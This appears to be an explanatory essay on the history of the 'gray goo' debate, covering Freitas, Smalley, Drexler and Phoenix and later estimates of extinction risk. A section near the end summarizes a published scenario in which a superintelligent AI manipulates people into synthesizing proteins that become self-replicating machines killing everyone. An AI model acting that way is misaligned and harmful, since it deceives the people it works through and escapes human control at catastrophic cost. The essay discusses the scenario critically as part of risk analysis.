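"Gray plankton" would grow on the seabed, using methane trapped in the sediment and carbon dioxide dissolved in the water, and later move onto land. Freitas calculated that existing instruments could detect its warmth once it weighed 20,000 metric tons worldwide, less than a billionth of the carbon available to it. This is too optimistic, because the signal would be 0.005 watts per square meter, a tenth of the figure he gave earlier in the paper for the average heat flow from the Earth's interior. He also treated the water as still, but currents and mixing would carry much of the heat away.

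"Gray lichens" would build themselves from the silicon, aluminum and iron in rocks and run on sunlight. Even if they spread perfectly, they would take 2.6 years to weigh as much as all living things, and by then they would have converted the top centimeter of the world's land. Regular soil samples would almost certainly reveal them well before that.

The hardest case Freitas considered was "gray dust," which would float in the air, build copies of itself from atmospheric gases and run on sunlight. It would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which he considered very difficult but theoretically possible. He calculated that the smallest version able to survive ultraviolet light long enough to keep multiplying would be about half a micron across and would copy itself in 46 minutes.

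If the dust starts as one such machine and the time needed to spread is ignored, it takes 1.85 days to reach 1 percent of the amount that would block the sun. Instruments of the time could detect dimming of about 1 percent. The dust blocks the sun completely at 2.0 days, which leaves about three and a half hours to respond. This is hard to reconcile with Freitas's statement in the abstract that all his scenarios appear to permit early detection. He suggested that improved dust monitors might pick up the particles at less than a hundred-millionth of the final amount, but at this growth rate that would leave only about 14 hours to respond.

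Wind would need weeks to carry the dust around the world from one release point, so the two-day schedule requires many release points. Once the dust blocks the sun, it cuts off its own power and stops growing exponentially. Freitas estimated that it would then need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. In that time, defenders could sweep the atmosphere with a planet-wide net of very fine fibers, carried by small robots that do not copy themselves. One pass would take about a day.

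Finney doubted the net would work, because defenders would also have to clear the dust out of every animal's lungs and start again if they missed any. Freitas estimated that at 1 percent of full dimming, each person's lungs would contain about 10,000 particles. Finney simply hoped that nobody could build such a machine.

### Detection and defense

Finney also criticized Freitas for treating detection as the hard part and defense as comparatively easy. Freitas had argued that defenders can stockpile machines in advance, that those machines need not spend effort on copying themselves, and that destroying a complicated device is usually easier than building one. He also considered deliberate attacks meant to kill living things instead of turning them into replicators, and concluded that defenders should act while the hostile population is still growing, because they lose most of these advantages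 afterwards.

Acting that early requires close surveillance. Freitas gave the example of about 10²¹ microscopic machines that would visit every plant and animal cell on Earth roughly once a year, while filling only about 1,000 cubic meters and using 10 gigawatts of power. Finney replied that such a system would be among the most sophisticated nanotechnology imaginable, yet Freitas had matched it against replicators less efficient than green plants. Finney wrote that gray goo could have wiped out the world ten times over by the time anybody could build the defense.

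Bradbury expected defenses to start much more simply, with existing instruments that measure heat and gases, and to improve as the threat became more advanced. He admitted that when he first read the paper, he thought 20 months was far too little time and everyone was doomed. He changed his mind after considering how defenders might monitor and respond. He thought defenders with weapons ready would need only days or weeks, so it hardly mattered whether they had seven months or 20. He also thought 20 months would not help if nobody took the threat seriously.

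That answer depends on defenses keeping pace with threats, and Drexler had wanted a head start because he expected them to fall behind. Freitas's heat calculation estimates how much warning defenders would have. A satellite can show them where an outbreak is, but they still need a way to destroy it without also destroying the forest it is in, and the calculation doesn't solve that problem.

### A narrow ban and a shield

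Freitas doubted that gray goo would arise by accident because a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would need an extremely detailed design. He expected it to come only from a long, deliberate effort or from experiments meant to create general-purpose artificial life, perhaps by letting designs evolve. In a later proposal for the Lifeboat Foundation, which studies threats to human survival, he suggested investigating whether carbon-based gray goo is possible at all. It would require the chemistry that builds its parts to work reliably enough at room temperature for the machines to copy themselves without errors, generation after generation.

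Freitas's first policy recommendation in 2000 was an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial life in nonbiological hardware, meaning machines that forage and copy themselves without help. He exempted software simulations, which he considered essential preparation, and living organisms, which other rules already governed. This ban is much narrower than the relinquishment Joy proposed, and it covers the experiments that Freitas thought might produce gray goo without anyone intending to build a weapon.

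He also wanted a long-term research program on defenses, including ways to tell friendly machines from hostile ones, and satellites to watch the Earth's surface continuously in infrared for unexplained hot spots. The satellites would work best against replicators that waste energy. If designers ever approached Drexler's 0.1 megajoules, the same mass of replicators copying at the same speed would give off a thousandth as much heat.

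Joy was not reassured, and later in 2000 he called a nanomachine shield "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it." Freitas and Merkle quoted him in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* and answered that an attack would succeed if nobody had developed countermeasures. They compared future emergency responses to firefighting, which ranges from a kitchen extinguisher to fleets of aircraft that drop fire retardant on burning forests.

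Joy worried that defenses against gray goo might be as dangerous as the goo itself. Freitas had partly addressed this in 2000 by recommending defensive machines that ideally could not copy themselves, so that a faulty one would remain a single faulty machine. But a design fault would affect all 10²¹ machines, which would be visiting the cells of every plant and animal on Earth.

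## The 2004 retreat by Drexler and Phoenix, and the scenario since

Joy and Freitas argued about what replicators would do once built, and Freitas calculated how fast they could do it. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Houston, thought nobody would ever build one. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules, and was a leading advocate of government funding for nanotechnology.

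### Smalley's objections

In September 2001, Smalley argued in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* that Drexler's tiny robots would never arrive. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, he wrote, so an assembler would need several fingers to control them all. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would not all fit in a space a nanometer wide. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that atoms would bond to the fingers, which often couldn't release them in the right place.

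Drexler and several colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, replied that ribosomes build proteins without either problem, so neither can be fundamental. An assembler would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbors, so it would not need a separate manipulator for each atom.

Drexler and Smalley continued the argument by letter in the magazine Chemical & Engineering News. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But enzymes work in water, he wrote, and water-based chemistry can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler wanted equally selective chemistry without water, he would have to invent it. Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices would replace the water by bringing together only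 the molecules meant to react. If a reaction gave the wrong product, he wrote, engineers would choose other molecules or another target. Smalley expected the reactions that worked reliably this way to make "a very, very short list."

The ribosome is a good answer to the argument about fingers but a poor one to the argument about water, because ribosomes work in water and make only proteins. Only experiments could show how long Smalley's list was. The US National Academy of Sciences later reviewed the question at Congress's request and left it open. According to a 2015 review by Open Philanthropy, an American funder, the Academy's committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but thought nobody could yet reliably predict such a system's speed, error rate or range of reactions.

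Smalley's objection, even if entirely correct, would not rule out a dangerous replicator, and it does much more damage to Drexler's plans for manufacturing. Smalley allowed that a replicator might be a water-based life-form with many weaknesses, and the things he said it could never make were items like radios and lasers. A replicator would need none of these to eat forests, since fungi digest wood using protein and water. Still, a replicator made of protein would be an engineered organism, without the better components that Drexler had expected to give machines their advantage over living things.

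Smalley also told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 school students near Houston and read 30 of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half of the writers assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried. Drexler thought that calming the public with false claims of impossibility would lead to a worse backlash. He also wrote that the factories he now proposed would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots." Six months later, he and Chris Phoenix made that argument in full.

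### "Safe exponential manufacturing"

Phoenix and Drexler published *Safe exponential manufacturing* in the journal *Nanotechnology* on June 9, 2004. They kept the arithmetic that had led Drexler to replicators. One fabricator, a machine much like a single assembler, would make about a nanogram (a billionth of a gram) of product in a year, close to the rate Drexler had assumed in 1986. Making a kilogram a year would therefore take around 10¹² fabricators, a number reached from a single fabricator in 40 doublings (2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹²).

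Manufacturers would still need to use machines to make more machines, but no machine would have to copy itself. A blacksmith uses a hammer and tongs to make more hammers and tongs, so the stock of tools can double repeatedly, even though a hammer makes nothing without the blacksmith. Phoenix and Drexler called such equipment autoproductive, meaning that it can be used to make its own duplicate, but only with substantial outside help.

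Their example was the nanofactory, a fixed machine about the size of a desktop printer. Drexler had published a design for one in 1992, which Freitas and Merkle describe in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Small organic molecules enter in solution, and a mechanism sorts and orients them. Ten stages of progressively larger machines then join small parts into bigger ones. After about an hour, the factory delivers an object that weighs a kilogram and measures about 20 centimeters. Its owner can assemble a second factory from a full set of parts.

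Gray goo requires what Phoenix and Drexler called a free-range self-replicator, which would need several abilities that a nanofactory lacks. One is living on natural matter. Soil and wood contain many compounds, and the replicator would have to recognize them, take them apart and discard what it couldn't use. A factory that receives purified chemicals needs equipment for only a few kinds of molecule. Digestive machinery would take up space and energy that could be used to make products.

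A free-range replicator would also have to carry a complete description of itself and a computer to read it. In a nanofactory, as in Merkle's broadcast architecture, one external computer can send the same instructions to all the fabricators at once. Giving each of a trillion fabricators its own copy would make each one bigger and slower to build. Using an external computer is also safer, because a fabricator with no instructions of its own has nothing to mutate and pass on, so it can't evolve.

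Finally, the replicator would have to move to find fuel and raw materials. A fabricator bolted down in a factory doesn't need to travel, gets its power through the frame and passes each part directly to the next machine. Free-floating machines would have to find one another before they could join their parts into anything large. According to the Institute of Physics press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a robot arm pulled out of such a factory is "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket."

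Phoenix and Drexler concluded that manufacturers could develop and use nanofactories without ever building anything that might accidentally become a runaway replicator. In their abstract, which accompanies the Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), they acknowledged that somebody could build one "with great difficulty and little incentive," and called for a ban on anything resembling one. They were more worried about weapons that do not replicate, because these would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment.

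### How far Drexler retreated

Newspapers reported that Drexler had changed his mind. In *Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'*, Rincon (2004) reported for the BBC that Drexler had backed away from his famous claim, but quoted him as saying that the scenario was "well within the realm of physical law." Nine days after the paper appeared, Drexler (2004) called gray goo "an obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for the Times Higher Education Supplement. He complained that an Australian newspaper had quoted him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, as warning of its use in weapons.

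Most of this was not new, because Drexler had treated abuse as the greater problem since 1986. The main change was in how goods would be manufactured. In *Engines of Creation*, making goods cheaply had depended on small self-copying machines. If nanofactories can do the job, gray goo becomes a separate project that somebody would have to pay for and that yields nothing to sell. This is a considerable retreat and makes the disaster less likely, but Drexler had made most of it by 1992, twelve years before the public heard about it.

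Drexler told the journal *Nature* in June 2004 that he wished he had never used the term "gray goo." In the Times Higher article he wrote that he would have picked something less "appealingly alliterative," and suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have drawn less attention. He stood by the warning because he still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks. But he would have started describing desktop factories earlier, so that people pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet instead of a swarm.

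Drexler's proposed name would have prevented some of the confusion that followed Joy's essay. But it would also have presupposed an answer to whether gray goo would arise by accident or by design, which is less helpful to a reader who wants to know whether an accident is possible.

### The limits of the argument

Phoenix and Drexler's argument about incentives applies only to people who want to make products. Someone who wants to destroy things, or threaten to, doesn't care that a free-range replicator is an inefficient way to manufacture goods. Phoenix himself told Open Philanthropy that somebody would probably try to make gray goo eventually.

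Nanofactories could also make the attempt easier. A general-purpose one would supply the most difficult tool, a machine that builds to atomic precision, and leave the attacker with the design work, which would still be very hard. In 2015 Drexler recommended "restricted" nanofactories that can make only a narrow range of products, much like the limited assemblers he had proposed in 1986. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), he thought that converting a well-designed restricted factory into a dangerous one would be very difficult, and that ensuring people built only safe factories was mainly an institutional problem. He also said that existing policy could not effectively stop someone from developing a nanofactory independently.

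In the same conversation he suggested that people in places without industry, such as parts of rural Africa, could feed a nanofactory from their surroundings by using a chemical processor to extract the elements it needs. This made one of the barriers from 2004 look weaker, because manufacturers would have a good commercial reason to develop at least one of the abilities that Phoenix and Drexler had described as a useless burden, that of turning natural matter into feedstock. The processor would be a separate unit, though, and the factory still couldn't move on its own or run without its computer.

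Unlike Joy's relinquishment, the proposed prohibition is narrow enough that people could obey it without giving up medicines or cheap computers. It would still need enforcement, and Drexler's 1986 argument against a ban on assemblers applies here too, because inspectors would be looking for something microscopic. They might do better to watch the factories, which are large enough to find.

Phoenix and Drexler had better grounds for ranking weapons above gray goo as a danger. Drexler estimated in 2015 that a nanofactory a meter across could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough power and cooling. His imaginary machine in the bottle of chemicals took the same time to copy itself. Ten doublings at that rate would turn one factory into about a thousand in under three hours, if people could assemble and supply them that quickly. A country with such factories could build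 up an arsenal faster than its rivals could respond. Open Philanthropy was especially concerned about new kinds of drones and about centrifuges for enriching uranium, neither of which has to copy itself.

### Accident and attack in estimates of extinction risk

Writers on human extinction had begun to separate accidents from attacks before 2004. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed sudden ways humanity could end, roughly in order of probability, and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. He listed accidental gray goo separately and well below it, because engineers could prevent accidents by avoiding self-replication or by making replicators depend on a rare chemical. He added that the distinction could blur, since people working under pressure might skip these precautions.

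In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes guessed the chances of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the medians. Participants gave weapons based on molecular nanotechnology a 25 percent chance of causing at least a million deaths, 10 percent for at least a billion and 5 percent for extinction. They gave extinction through a nanotechnology accident only 0.5 percent. Superintelligent AI also received 5 percent for extinction, but only 10 percent for at least a million deaths, so the participants thought nanotechnology weapons were at least as dangerous as AI.

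The survey was informal, and people who attend a conference on catastrophes may be unusually worried about them. The 5 percent figure covers every kind of nanotechnology weapon, including those that don't replicate, so it isn't an estimate for gray goo. The tenfold gap between the estimates for weapons and accidents is more informative than either number, and it agrees with what Drexler and Phoenix had been saying.

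Nanotechnology later lost its place near the top of such lists. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord grouped it with "other" human-made risks instead of giving it a separate estimate. He put their combined risk at one in 50 over the next century, compared with one in ten for AI. Nanotechnology must have dropped partly because molecular manufacturing had made so little progress.

Open Philanthropy had looked into the subject in 2015, relying mainly on conversations with five specialists: Drexler, Phoenix, the physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty, and the neurotechnologist Adam Marblestone. None of them thought gray goo was an urgent concern. Jones and Marblestone considered it a distant and perhaps unlikely possibility, while Drexler and Phoenix expected other dangers from molecular manufacturing to arrive first. Open Philanthropy remained highly uncertain whether gray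 goo was feasible, to what extent molecular manufacturing would help someone make it, and whether anyone would want to.

They also found hardly anyone working on the technology. The US government's nanotechnology program had a budget of more than $1.5 billion for 2015 but no focused effort toward molecular manufacturing. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, one of the few organizations devoted to the subject, took in $2,194 in 2013. Drexler and Phoenix had thought that a dangerously powerful form of the technology might be possible within a decade, given heavy investment and agreement on how to proceed. The investment never came, so their estimate wasn't tested in the decade that followed.

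### Replicators in arguments about AI

Drexler had discussed replicators alongside thinking machines in 1986, and some later writers combined the two in a single scenario. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described how an AI far more intelligent than people might kill everyone. The AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and persuades somebody to mix the proteins. They form a simple nanofactory, which leads to diamond-like "bacteria" that run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from the air. The "bacteria" spread around the world and kill everyone at once.

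These machines resemble Freitas's "gray dust," but they would need to multiply far less, because they would only have to reach people to poison them rather than block the sun as the dust would.

The scenario also weakens the argument from incentives. Phoenix and Drexler could leave out foraging, mobility and stored instructions because a factory's owners would provide chemicals, transport and control. An AI operating without human help would have a use for all three.

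The difficult step is from proteins to diamond. Proteins are soft and work in water, and Jones told Open Philanthropy that he doubted engineers could use such "soft" systems to develop "hard" ones. Moriarty thought molecular manufacturing would work only with a limited range of materials. An AI could search for a route much faster than chemists can, but only among reactions that exist, and Smalley's short list would limit it too. Drexler thinks there is a route through a series of machines that start out in solution and gradually replace the water with mechanical transport, though he had not written much about that transition.

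Yudkowsky offered the scenario as one example of what a superior intelligence might do. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argued that people would lose to such an AI whatever method it used. A flaw in the chemistry therefore counts against this scenario but leaves their broader argument about AI mostly intact. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) opens with an unstoppable disease, a nuclear war and the conversion of the Earth into paper clip factories. The last comes from a thought experiment about an AI with a badly chosen goal, and its outcome is close to gray goo.

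### Molecular manufacturing by the end of 2026

Nobody had built a nanofactory or a free-range self-replicator by December 2026. Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, calls the nanofactory a long-term goal but lists several relevant things researchers can now do: make artificial molecular machines, move individual atoms, fold DNA into planned shapes and design proteins with AI. Protein design matters most for Drexler's plans, because he proposed it in 1981 as the first step toward machines that position molecules.

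In a 2004 post on his blog Soft Machines, *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, Jones had argued that in some areas soft and biological approaches might have more effect than Drexler's diamond-like machinery, and much sooner. The best-developed work of 2026 mostly uses such approaches. In DNA origami, strands of DNA fold themselves into shapes a designer has specified, and researchers are testing these shapes for delivering drugs and arranging electronic parts. Dam (2026), in *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics*, lists stability, safety in the body and large-scale manufacture among the remaining obstacles. A replicator that could spread through a forest would have to overcome the problems of stability and large-scale manufacture without human help.

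Existing microscopic robots are even less independent. *Shape-Shifting Nanorobots Assemble Into Chains, Ribbons, and Swarms on Demand* (Chandrashekar, 2026) describes machines meant to treat cancer or break down pollutants. They can gather into swarms, as Crichton's did, but they carry no power supply. Light drives them, and an operator steers them with magnets.
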